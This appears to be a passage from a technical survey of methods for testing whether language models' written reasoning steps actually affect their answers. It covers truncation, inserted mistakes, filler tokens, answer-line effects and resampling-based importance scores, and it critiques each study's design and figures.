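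Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared internal and written answers at each step of the reasoning, in nine open models on seven benchmarks. They passed the model's internal activations through its output layer to read off the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed when this exceeded 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the 168,302 mismatches their detectors flagged, 58.0% were steps where the internal signal barely moved, which they interpret as writing that continues after the answer is fixed. Their signal tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model has settled on a wrong one.

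They then ran a paired truncation test on 2,088 traces in which this was the only kind of mismatch. They cut each trace at a flagged step, forced an answer, and compared its accuracy with that of an answer forced one or two steps away in the same trace. A positive difference means the flagged step was the better place to stop.

| Benchmark | Traces | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
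| ProsQA (planning) | 39 | +10.3 (2.6 to 20.5) |
| Logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 (2.5 to 13.5) |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 (2.8 to 12.9) |
| MMLU-Pro | 400 | +4.5 (1.8 to 7.5) |
| MATH-500 | 363 | −0.3 (−4.4 to 4.1) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 161 | −0.6 (−4.3 to 3.1) |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | 400 | −4.5 (−9.8 to 0.8) |

The difference was 2.8 points over all benchmarks, and 7.8 points when Li and colleagues compared the flagged step with a random one. They treat this as their cleanest causal evidence that the flagged text doesn't contribute to the answer. The evidence is weaker than that, because they chose the flagged step in each trace where the correct answer had its highest probability. Accuracy should be high after a cut at such a step whether or not the surrounding text was useful. The null results on MATH-500 and GPQA also show that the finding doesn't extend to the harder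 calculations.

In a second test, which avoids truncation, Li and colleagues replaced the flagged step with text of equal length from another trace and kept the rest of the original. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step. This is better evidence that the model could do without the flagged step, although other steps may have contained the same information. On PrOntoQA, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

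### Early decisions that a forced answer misses

Bogdan and colleagues used early answering to score individual sentences. They interrupted the model before and after each sentence, sampled 100 forced answers each time, and measured the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. They call this score forced-answer importance, and sentences containing calculations scored highest.

Their case study shows what the score leaves out. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. It works out 419,430 by sentence 33 and reaches 19 by sentence 41.

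When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue normally from sentence 13, its chance of ending at 19 rose sharply. Forced answers at that point missed the change, because the model had chosen a method that would work but had not yet done the calculation. The two procedures estimate different probabilities:

- forced answer: P(a | q, r<sub>1</sub> … r<sub>i</sub>, answer now)
- normal continuation: P(a | q, r<sub>1</sub> … r<sub>i</sub>, keep writing)

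A good plan can raise the second while leaving the first near zero. The calculations that follow then raise the first, and early answering credits them with an outcome that the plan had already made likely. The commitment boundary has the same limitation. It marks when the model can state its answer under pressure, and the decision that led there may have come much earlier. (The section on resampling covers the scores based on normal continuation.)

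The cue can also disturb the model, since it interrupts the text where the model would not have stopped. Boppana and colleagues saw signs of this in smaller distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, but the probes did not become less accurate.

### Whether the later text is useless

A model may still check its answer after the answer settles, and a check can matter even if it usually finds no error. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about Python 3, and the probe reaches 90% confidence in the option that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model identifies the difference between the versions and changes its answer, so stopping it when the probe reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer.

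This example would not count as text after settling, because the answer changed. This is a general problem with judging later text by the curve. When a check finds an error, the settling point moves to after the check. The text after settling therefore contains only checks that found nothing, so it looks useless even if checking improves accuracy overall.

A fairer test is to stop the model by a rule that doesn't depend on how the trace ends, then compare accuracy over all problems. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU once the probe's confidence reached 95%, which saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Scalena and colleagues' rule did worse on logic puzzles, where gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while saving only 6% of tokens. Some of the loss comes from probes that trigger the stop too early. On recall questions, then, most of the later text makes no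 difference to the answer, but the logic puzzle results don't support extending this to reasoning in general. Scalena and colleagues add that later text may adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions, and forcing an answer measures neither effect.

### What a truncation result supports

Suppose the probability of 29 in the pens problem is 0.10 from the question alone, and 0.95 whether the chain is cut after step 2 or step 3. Then steps 1 and 2, followed by the cue, are enough for the model to answer 29, but the question alone is not.

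It doesn't show that the model had worked out 29 by the end of step 2, since the model could have subtracted the 7 after reading the cue. It also doesn't separate step 1 from step 2, since both contain the 36. Nor does it show whether the model uses step 3 when it answers normally. To test that, an experimenter has to change step 3 and leave the first two steps alone.

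## Deleting and altering written steps

To test whether an answer depends on one particular step, an experimenter can delete the step or change it. They then have to decide what to do with the text after it. Suppose step k of an n-step trace becomes r′<sub>k</sub>, and s is the cue that makes the model answer. There are three options:

- keep the later steps: P(a | q, r<sub>1</sub> … r′<sub>k</sub> … r<sub>n</sub>, s)
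- cut the later steps: P(a | q, r<sub>1</sub> … r′<sub>k</sub>, s)
- regenerate the later steps: let the model continue from r′<sub>k</sub> to a new ending, and count how often it reaches a.

Keeping the steps that follow an edit measures the edit's direct effect on the answer, and regenerating them measures its total effect. Cutting them makes the model answer immediately, so the measured effect leaves out whatever the step would have led the model to write next.

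The text after the original step needs the same treatment as the text after the edited one. If an experimenter regenerates the text after an edit but compares the new answer with the one from the original trace, some answers will differ only because the model sampled different text the second time. If the experimenter cuts the text after the edit but leaves the original trace whole, the difference in answers includes the effect of the cut.

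Five kinds of edit are in common use:

| Edit | Example from the pens trace | Later steps | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove step 2 | Usually kept | The model used something in the step that the remaining text doesn't supply |
| Inserted mistake | Step 1 becomes "3 times 12 is 46" | Regenerated or kept | If regenerated, the mistake carried through the later reasoning; if kept, the model followed it despite the later text |
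| Paraphrase | Step 2 becomes "That makes 36 pens" | Usually regenerated | The wording mattered, provided the meaning is the same |
| Filler | The whole trace becomes a row of dots | None left | The model needed the content of the trace as well as its length |
| Minimal counterfactual edit | Step 2 becomes "So there are 38 pens" | Kept or cut | The model used that particular value |

Deleting a step and altering it can give different results. If we delete "So there are 36 pens", the model can still take the 36 from step 1. If we change the 36 to 38, the model has two conflicting numbers and may use the wrong one. Altering a step can therefore change the answer even when the model could have reached the same answer without that step.

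### Content and extra computing time

A chain of thought could help a model for reasons other than what it states. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation, so length alone might help. The wording might also carry information that a human reader can't see. Lanham and colleagues tested these possibilities in 2023 with inserted mistakes, paraphrases and filler, on the same eight tasks they used for early answering.

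To insert a mistake, Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of the chain so that it was wrong. The original model then finished the chain from there. In their illustration, the edit changes the value of 5! from 120 to 100, and the model goes on to write that the final answer is 100. They scored the results with the same area over the curve as before. It ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA, and was higher than the early-answering score on every task. The tasks ranked in almost the same order on both tests.

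These scores show that mistakes often carried through to the answer, but they measure only roughly how often. The model sampled its continuations with some randomness, so some answers would have changed even without a mistake. Regenerating the text after the original, correct sentence would show how many. Multiple-choice options can also hide a mistake's effect. In one AQuA example, the correct result was 7.2%, but a mistake led the model to 6%, which wasn't an option, and it chose 4.67%. If it had chosen the closest option, 7.2%, its answer would have stayed the same even though its reasoning had followed the mistake.

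In the paraphrase test, a model that wasn't given the question reworded the first part of the chain, and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy barely changed on almost all tasks, so the benefit of a chain is unlikely to come from information hidden in its wording. Lanham and colleagues did not paraphrase whole chains, because the last steps nearly always state the answer and the original model could have copied it. Because the original model wrote the last part in its own words, the test can't rule out hidden information there.

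The filler test replaced the chain of thought with dots, varying their number from zero to the length of the longest of 100 chains sampled for the question. The dots did not improve accuracy. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had the model write the uninformative symbols itself, whereas the experimenters supplied the dots in the previous test. They asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter words in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 got none right at most shifts. When it wrote out the decoded letters one at a time, its accuracy averaged 32%. They then told it to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded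 letter. In a second version, they explicitly asked it to think of the right letter without writing it down. GPT-4 did about as badly in both versions as with the plain prompt, even though it still had a line of text for every letter, which gave it some extra computation.

Both studies found that extra tokens without content did not help, so the models needed the chain's content. They may also have needed the extra computing time. Many newer models, however, do gain from such filler tokens.

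The written steps also did not always determine the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer, using a shift of 13, which is common on the internet. For 100 common words, the steps spelled out the wrong word 84 times, but GPT-4 still gave the right word in 55 of those cases. For 100 nonsense strings, the steps were also wrong 84 times, but the final answer was right in only 19 of those cases. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had two routes to an answer, one through the written letters and one through memory, and that it favoured likely words. For the same reason, inserting a mistake into one of these chains might not change the answer.

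### One-word edits and recalled answers

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, examined the role of memory directly. They gave four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters the same 1,347 exam questions in eight languages. Models have usually seen less text in languages such as Yoruba than in English, so they should recall fewer facts in those languages. Another model replaced one word in each chain with its opposite, and the researchers left the text after it unchanged. They call this test Adding Mistakes, the name Lanham and colleagues gave their own test, but it measures a direct effect rather than a total one.

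On questions that mainly need knowledge, the edit changed the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. Among knowledge questions with a usable response in both languages, the edit changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On questions that mainly need reasoning, the counts were much closer, at 73 for Yoruba and 40 for English. Resck and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their written reasoning when they can't recall the answer.

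The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison has flaws. The models gave a usable chain and answer for 97% of the questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba. Only 49–67% of the edits, depending on the language, were the single substitution the experimenters had asked for. When they kept only those edits, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions halved and was no longer statistically significant. The figure for English may also be low partly because the text after the edit could still state the original answer or lead to it.

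Resck and colleagues' paraphrases changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the one-word mistakes did. This looks very different from Lanham and colleagues' result, partly because Lanham and colleagues measured accuracy, which can stay the same while some answers go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Another reason is that Resck and colleagues' paraphrasing model rewrote much of the text. The median similarity to the original was between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the language, compared with at least 0.99 for the one-word edits. Resck and colleagues therefore treat their paraphrases as a form of corruption. Researchers who use paraphrases to test the effect of wording need to check that the meaning stayed the same.

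### Removing each unit in turn

The tests so far measure effects on the answer alone. AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, also measures how each step affects every later step. It divides the question into units x<sub>1</sub> … x<sub>S</sub> and the model's output, including the answer, into units y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>T</sub>. The procedure is:

1. Run the model over the complete text and record the probability of every token.
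2. Remove one unit, keep all the others and run the model over the shortened text.
3. For each output unit y<sub>t</sub> that remains, compute the average log probability of its tokens, L<sub>t</sub>.
4. Put the unit back and repeat with the next one.
5. For each output unit, fit a linear model to the results.

The linear model is

L<sub>t</sub> ≈ Σ<sub>s=1…S</sub> α<sub>s,t</sub> I(x<sub>s</sub>) + Σ<sub>τ=1…t−1</sub> β<sub>τ,t</sub> I(y<sub>τ</sub>) + γ<sub>t</sub>,

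where I is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient β<sub>τ,t</sub> is the importance of output unit τ for the later unit t, α<sub>s,t</sub> is the same for a unit of the question, and γ<sub>t</sub> is a constant. An optional penalty pushes small coefficients towards zero.

When the experimenter removes one unit at a time and uses no penalty, the fit is exact, and each coefficient is the fall in log probability caused by removing that unit. If removing step 1 of the pens trace lowers the average log probability of step 2 from −0.3 to −1.1, β<sub>1,2</sub> is 0.8. The regression becomes useful when the experimenter also removes units in pairs, because it combines all the measurements into one set of scores.

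Scoring takes little compute because the model never has to write anything. One run over a text gives the probability of every token in it, so a single removal provides scores for all the later units. S + T removals therefore take S + T runs, even though the number of pairs of units grows with the square of the number of units. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, but scoring them all takes 144 runs plus one for the original text. Dividing the same trace into twice as many units doubles the compute, and making the trace twice as long more than doubles it because each run also has more text to process.

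Because the method keeps the later steps, each score measures a direct effect. In the pens trace, step 1 might strongly affect step 2 but have little direct effect on the answer, so the full set of scores can show a path from step 1 to the answer through step 2 that a test on the answer would miss. But a high score doesn't always mean that one step supplied the content of another. Step 2 begins with "So", which is less natural when nothing comes before it. Removing step 1 could lower the probability of that word without affecting the probability of the 36.

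### Testing a step with its context intact and altered

Zhao and colleagues combine the two tests of a step described earlier into a True Thinking Score. In both tests, they cut the trace after the step, add the cue "The final result is" and measure the probability of the model's original answer. If E<sub>intact</sub> is the fall in this probability when they alter the step in its original context, and E<sub>altered</sub> is the fall when they alter it in a context with shifted numbers, then

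TTS = ½ (|E<sub>intact</sub>| + |E<sub>altered</sub>|).

Here are invented figures for step 2 of the pens trace:

| Step 1 | P(29) if step 2 says 36 | P(29) if step 2 says 38 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 times 12 is 36" | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| "3 times 12 is 38" | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

Testing step 2 with the context intact would suggest that it has almost no influence. But with step 1 altered, the model depends heavily on step 2 for the correct number. The score is the average of the two effects, ½ (0.01 + 0.65) = 0.33.

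Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect on the answer, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. For these steps, the two effects add up to no more than one percentage point. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

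These shares probably overstate how much of the text is unnecessary. The trace ends at the step being tested, so the score leaves out any effect that step has through later ones. If the model has only a 2% chance of giving its eventual answer when stopped after step 5 of 50, altering step 5 can't lower that chance by more than two points, even if every later step builds on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, as one would expect if early steps score low for this reason.

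They also tested the scores by deleting many steps together. When they removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from what was left, its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the higher-scoring steps instead. Deleting steps together gives better evidence than deleting them one at a time, because duplicate steps are more likely to disappear together. But high-scoring steps tend to come late in the trace, where the answer often appears, so the model may have copied the answer from the half that remained.

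Zhao and colleagues also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with half the steps removed. Its average token use per MATH problem then fell from 732 to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. They report a 66% reduction in tokens, but these figures give a reduction of one third. The model could therefore learn to solve these problems with less text, but its answers may have depended on the extra text before this training.

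### How influence changes along the chain

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered steps at different positions in a chain to see where they matter most. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems each in grade-school mathematics, symbolic logic and bracket matching, and kept only chains with correct answers. A typical edit changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". They discarded edits that changed the length by more than two tokens or made the text too improbable for the model.

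After altering step k, they cut the later steps and measured the model's margin, M. This is the raw score the model gives the correct answer's first token minus the highest score it gives any other token. Their measure is the percentage by which the margin falls:

NLDD = 100 × (M<sub>clean</sub> − M<sub>corrupt</sub>) / |M<sub>clean</sub>|.

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. A value above 100 means that some other token now has a higher score than the correct one. (The paper first divides both margins by a constant for each model, to make models comparable, but this constant cancels out of the formula.)

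On the mathematics problems, the average was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B, so the edits had large effects. Ye and colleagues call the position with the largest average effect the reasoning horizon. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and argue that the text after it contributes little or even does harm. Their detailed results vary more than this. For mathematics, the peak was at step 5 or 6 of a listed 8. For symbolic logic, it was at step 11 of 16 for Gemma but at the last step for the other two models, so they had no text after the horizon.

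The comparison also has the problem described at the start of this section, because the clean chain is complete and the altered one stops at step k. NLDD therefore combines the effect of the mistake with the effect of losing the later steps. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low value could mean either that the model did not use step k or that the earlier steps were already enough. A late peak might also occur because the model treats a wrong number near the end as the final answer. Cutting the clean chain at step k as well would isolate the effect of the mistake.

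Gemma's result on the logic problems was unusual because it answered 99% of them correctly with an average NLDD of −52. The negative score means that altering and cutting the chain made the model more confident in the right answer on average. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the reasoning was post hoc. But the text must have influenced the model for its confidence to change, so the result is better evidence that some of the text was unhelpful than that the model didn't use it.

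### The effect of an answer line

Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 29". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia shows that this line can determine which steps appear important. He divided solutions into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by adding one to numbers and swapping operations such as plus and minus. He left the rest unchanged and asked the model for the answer. He then removed the answer line and repeated the test.

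| Accuracy after corrupting | Nothing | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, GSM8K, with answer line | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, GSM8K, line removed | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B, MATH, with answer | 69% | 72% | 66% | 6% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B, MATH, answer removed | 54% | 56% | 39% | 51% |

When the GSM8K solutions included the answer line, corrupting their last third lowered Qwen's accuracy by 76 points, while corrupting either of the other thirds did not lower it. Without the line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, and the middle third became the most sensitive. The same shift occurred on MATH. Testing only solutions with the answer line could therefore wrongly suggest that the important reasoning happens at the end. On a set of synthetic problems whose solutions had no answer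 line and defined the key quantities at the start, the first third mattered most, and corrupting it reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%.

Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B was right every time when both were correct, 95% of the time when only the steps were corrupted, 40% of the time when only the answer line was wrong, and 2% of the time when both were wrong. The answer line mattered more than the steps, but when the line was wrong, correct steps still raised accuracy from 2% to 40%.

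#### Conflicting answers and model size

Garcia also ran larger models on the test with correct steps and a wrong answer line. The last column shows the share of problems on which the model gave that wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, correct line | Accuracy, wrong line | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 0.63 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 33% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 1.00 |
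| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B | 99% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 0.01 |

Apart from Phi-3-mini, which often failed even with a correct line, the models from 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63–100% of cases. The rate was 30% for Phi-4 and 1% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Part of this difference comes from the test, because Qwen 2.5-3B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral saw a more strongly worded wrong line than Phi-4 and the largest Qwen did. The scoring that gave Qwen 2.5-7B 100% also ignored minus signs, and its rate with exact matching was 30%. With the ordinary wording, the rates for Qwen 2.5 were 59% at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The rate therefore falls with size within this one family, but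 the size at which models stop following the line is uncertain.

Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases when it was at the end, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header before the question. Training to follow instructions doesn't explain why the model followed the wrong answer, because a version without that training did so more often (90%).

#### Readout and generation

These experiments all measure readout. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B at different points during generation, the model got 2% of answers right after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after completing the solution. But when he put a wrong answer line at the end of the model's own solutions, it followed the line 69% of the time, about as often as with solutions written by someone else. So the difference between generation and readout described earlier also appears when a model reads its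 own work.

This problem affects any test that leaves an answer in the text after the edit, including deletions of early steps, AttriCoT's scores for the answer, and Zhao and colleagues' shortened traces. Garcia presents his experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but their mistake test is less affected. They regenerated the text after each mistake, so the model had to write a new conclusion before it could copy one.

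Garcia recommends three controls for corruption studies:

1. Run the question-only control described earlier.
2. Record where the text states the answer, and repeat the test without that statement.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

The second control can itself cause errors. When Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Phi-3-mini gave answers with the wrong sign on 58 of 100 problems, and Qwen 2.5-7B did so on 94. A more neutral sentence solved the problem for Phi-3-mini, but Qwen 2.5-7B still got only 27% right, compared with 61% with the answer line. On the 76 problems Qwen 2.5-7B solved both with and without the line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and by about 11 without it. This agrees with the results for the smaller Qwen, but it covers only the quarter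 of problems where removing the line did no harm.

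## Resampling steps from the model itself

In resampling, the experimenter goes back to a point in the trace, has the model continue from there many times, and counts how often it reaches each answer. The model writes the new text itself. In the tests described so far, that text came from an experimenter, a rule or another model, so the model under study might never have written it. Resampling also replaces the later text, which many of those tests left in place for the model to copy.

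### One trace among many

A model that samples its tokens will usually write a different trace when given the same question again. On the pens problem, most traces might start by multiplying 3 by 12, while a few wrongly take 7 pens out of every box and end at 15. A single trace is one draw from this distribution, so it shows that the model can reach 29 after writing step 1, but not how often it does so or how often it reaches 29 by another route. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is therefore too little evidence for a causal claim.

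To measure the effect of step i:

1. Keep the question and the steps before step i.
2. Let the model continue from there to a final answer, many times. Each continuation is a rollout, and each begins with the model's own replacement for step i.
3. Put the original step i back and sample the same number of rollouts from just after it.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers.

The rollouts from just after step i are also the rollouts from just before step i + 1, so a trace of n steps needs n + 1 sets of rollouts.

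Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define the quantity that each set estimates. After k steps, the probability of answer a is

p<sub>k</sub>(a) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c | q, r<sub>1</sub> … r<sub>k</sub>) P(a | q, r<sub>1</sub> … r<sub>k</sub>, c),

where the sum runs over every possible continuation c. Nobody can list all the continuations, so researchers use the share of rollouts that end in a.

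Here are invented results for 100 rollouts from just before step 1 of the pens trace:

| First sentence of the rollout | Rollouts | Reach 29 | Reach 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as step 1 | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| Different meaning | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 25 |

Suppose we run another 100 rollouts from just after step 1, and 90 reach 29 while the other 10 reach 15. Each of the measures below uses these numbers differently.

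#### Forking tokens

An early version of the method worked on single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write one response per question, for 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every token, they substituted up to ten alternatives that had a probability of at least 5%, one at a time, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They averaged the resulting answers, weighted by the probability of each alternative, to get an answer distribution for every position. They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in this distribution along the response.

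They found at least one such change in 63% of responses to a task about joining the last letters of names, in 43% on MMLU, and in none on a coin-flipping task. In one question, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year. Some other changes came at seemingly trivial tokens, such as an opening bracket.

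### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to sentences in the long traces of reasoning models. Let A be the final answer in rollouts from just after sentence S<sub>i</sub>, and A′ the answer in rollouts from just before it. A simple score is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which they call resampling importance:

D( p(A′) ‖ p(A) ).

For step 1 of the pens trace, this is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.90) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.09. The score is low partly because 70 of the 100 rollouts began by restating step 1, so they say little about what happens without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the rollouts whose first sentence, T<sub>i</sub>, differs in meaning from S<sub>i</sub>. This gives counterfactual importance:

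D( p(A′ | T<sub>i</sub> ≉ S<sub>i</sub>) ‖ p(A) ).

In the example, 12 of the 30 remaining rollouts reach 29, and the score rises to 0.40 ln(0.40/0.90) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.10) ≈ 0.75.

They compared meanings by using a small model to turn each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and measuring how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. They counted two sentences as different if this similarity was below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and resampled sentences. Because the threshold is the median, about half of all replacements count as different regardless of their meaning. The filter may also work badly for arithmetic. "3 times 12 is 36" and "3 times 12 is 46" share almost all their words, so it would probably treat them as equivalent and discard the replacement that matters most.

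#### Plans, doubts and calculations

The main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the 20 traces from ten MATH problems described earlier, and 100 rollouts per sentence. Bogdan and colleagues ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. About 33% were calculations, 20% recalled facts, 16% made plans, and 14% expressed uncertainty or backtracked.

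Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts, whereas calculations had scored highest with forced answers. An 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama gave similar results to the first model on the same ten problems.

The difference makes sense if a plan determines which calculations follow. Once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, the conversion is fairly predictable, so resampling one line of it will usually produce much the same line. Resampling calculations did yield fewer replacements with a different meaning than resampling plans. But the similarity filter may also have lowered the scores of calculations by discarding replacements with wrong numbers, and ten problems are too few to establish a general ranking.

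The scores also become unreliable when few replacements differ, and Bogdan and colleagues warn about cases with fewer than ten. If only 5 of 100 replacements differ and 3 of those lead to 29, the estimate is 60%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. This affects predictable sentences the most, which are often calculations.

#### Effects on later sentences

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a sentence like S<sub>j</sub> appears later when S<sub>i</sub> is present and when a different sentence replaces it:

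P(S<sub>j</sub> appears | S<sub>i</sub>) − P(S<sub>j</sub> appears | T<sub>i</sub> ≉ S<sub>i</sub>).

In one trace, the model calculated how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The sentence "So, the difference is 187 - 98 = 89" raised the chance of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24. That second sentence raised by 0.32 the chance that the model would decide to go through each step again. The final answer was still wrong because the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49.

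This is a score between a pair of units, although Wei and colleagues write that resampling gives none. It measures a total effect, so it can't separate a direct link between two sentences from an indirect one through the text between them. It also needs many rollouts, unlike Wei and colleagues' method.

### Advantage

Du and colleagues measure a step by how much it changes the chance of one particular answer. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches that answer when it continues from text s, and Q(s, r) the same probability after step r is added. The advantage of the step, a term from reinforcement learning, is

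A(s, r) = Q(s, r) − V(s).

For step 1 of the pens trace, this is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Unlike KL divergence, advantage is negative when a step makes the answer less likely. Du and colleagues mostly compute advantage for the answer that the original trace reached, and call this self-advantage. They also report a version for the correct answer.

The advantages of all the steps in a trace add up to a fixed total. The value after one step is the value before the next, so the intermediate terms cancel and leave

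Σ A = V(end) − V(start).

If 95% of rollouts from the question alone reach 29, all the steps together can add only 0.05, however heavily the model uses them.

Advantage has a simple relation to the counterfactual comparison. Let π be the probability that the model writes step r or an equivalent, and let Q̄ be the average chance of reaching the answer after any other step. The value before the step is an average over both cases:

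V = πQ + (1 − π)Q̄.

Subtracting this from Q gives

A = (1 − π)(Q − Q̄), so Q − Q̄ = A / (1 − π).

In the pens example, π is 0.70 and 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50. This equals the difference between 0.90 and 0.40 in the invented results. Du and colleagues proved this relation but didn't use the counterfactual version in their experiments, because it is hard to decide when two steps count as different.

#### Telling a real change from noise

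Du and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts at each point, which is too few to compare one step with the next. With 50 rollouts on each side and a value near one half, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.28. Detecting a change of 0.1 equally well would take about 392 rollouts on each side. Testing every step in a long trace would also produce many false alarms.

They get more from the same rollouts by assuming that the value stays level for a while and then jumps:

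1. Divide the trace into segments with a constant value, choosing the division that best fits the counts and charging a penalty for each boundary. They set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated flat traces would get any boundary.
2. Pool all the rollouts in the segments on either side of a boundary, and keep the boundary only if the jump is larger than 0.1 with a probability of at least 95%.
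3. Discard the boundary if the data can't place the jump at a single step.

A segment of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts, which is enough to detect small jumps. Du and colleagues call the steps that pass this changepoint test "consequential".

In simulations, the test found 96% of jumps of 0.3 but only about half of jumps of 0.15, and it almost never labelled a step in a flat trace. Du and colleagues also checked it on real traces by splitting the rollouts in half. Between 97% and 99% of the steps it selected with one half held up in the other, compared with 10–36% for a test that compared neighbouring steps. Its main weakness is gradual change. When the value rose evenly over five steps in a simulation, the test attributed the rise to a single step in 81% of cases. Du and colleagues estimate that 4–13% of real traces contain such a slope when they measure self-advantage.

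#### How often a step is consequential

Du and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on six sets of mathematics problems. In their main test set, 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% were with it on. Traces are much longer with thinking mode on, so the smaller share can still mean several steps.

These figures don't show that the model could have done without the other 98% of its steps. The test misses many small jumps and discards about a quarter of the sufficiently large ones because it can't locate them precisely. Many steps may also each contribute a little, or the model may have been likely to reach the answer from the start.

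In correct responses with thinking mode off, steps that expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work were most often consequential. In correct responses with thinking mode on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were. In incorrect responses, steps that stated the final answer were most often consequential in both modes. These results agree with Bogdan and colleagues' findings about uncertainty but not about calculations. The two studies used different models, units and measures, so the reason for the disagreement isn't clear.

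Du and colleagues also found that 61% of responses in thinking mode had a high chance of a correct answer from the first step, compared with 24% without it. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. That doesn't follow, because the rollouts used to estimate that chance all contain reasoning. A high chance at the first step means that the model reliably gets the answer when it can reason in writing, but it might fail every time without doing so. The question-only control would test whether the model needs the written reasoning. Du and colleagues also left out thinking traces of more than 600 steps, which probably removed some of the hardest problems.

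#### Adding an expert's opinion

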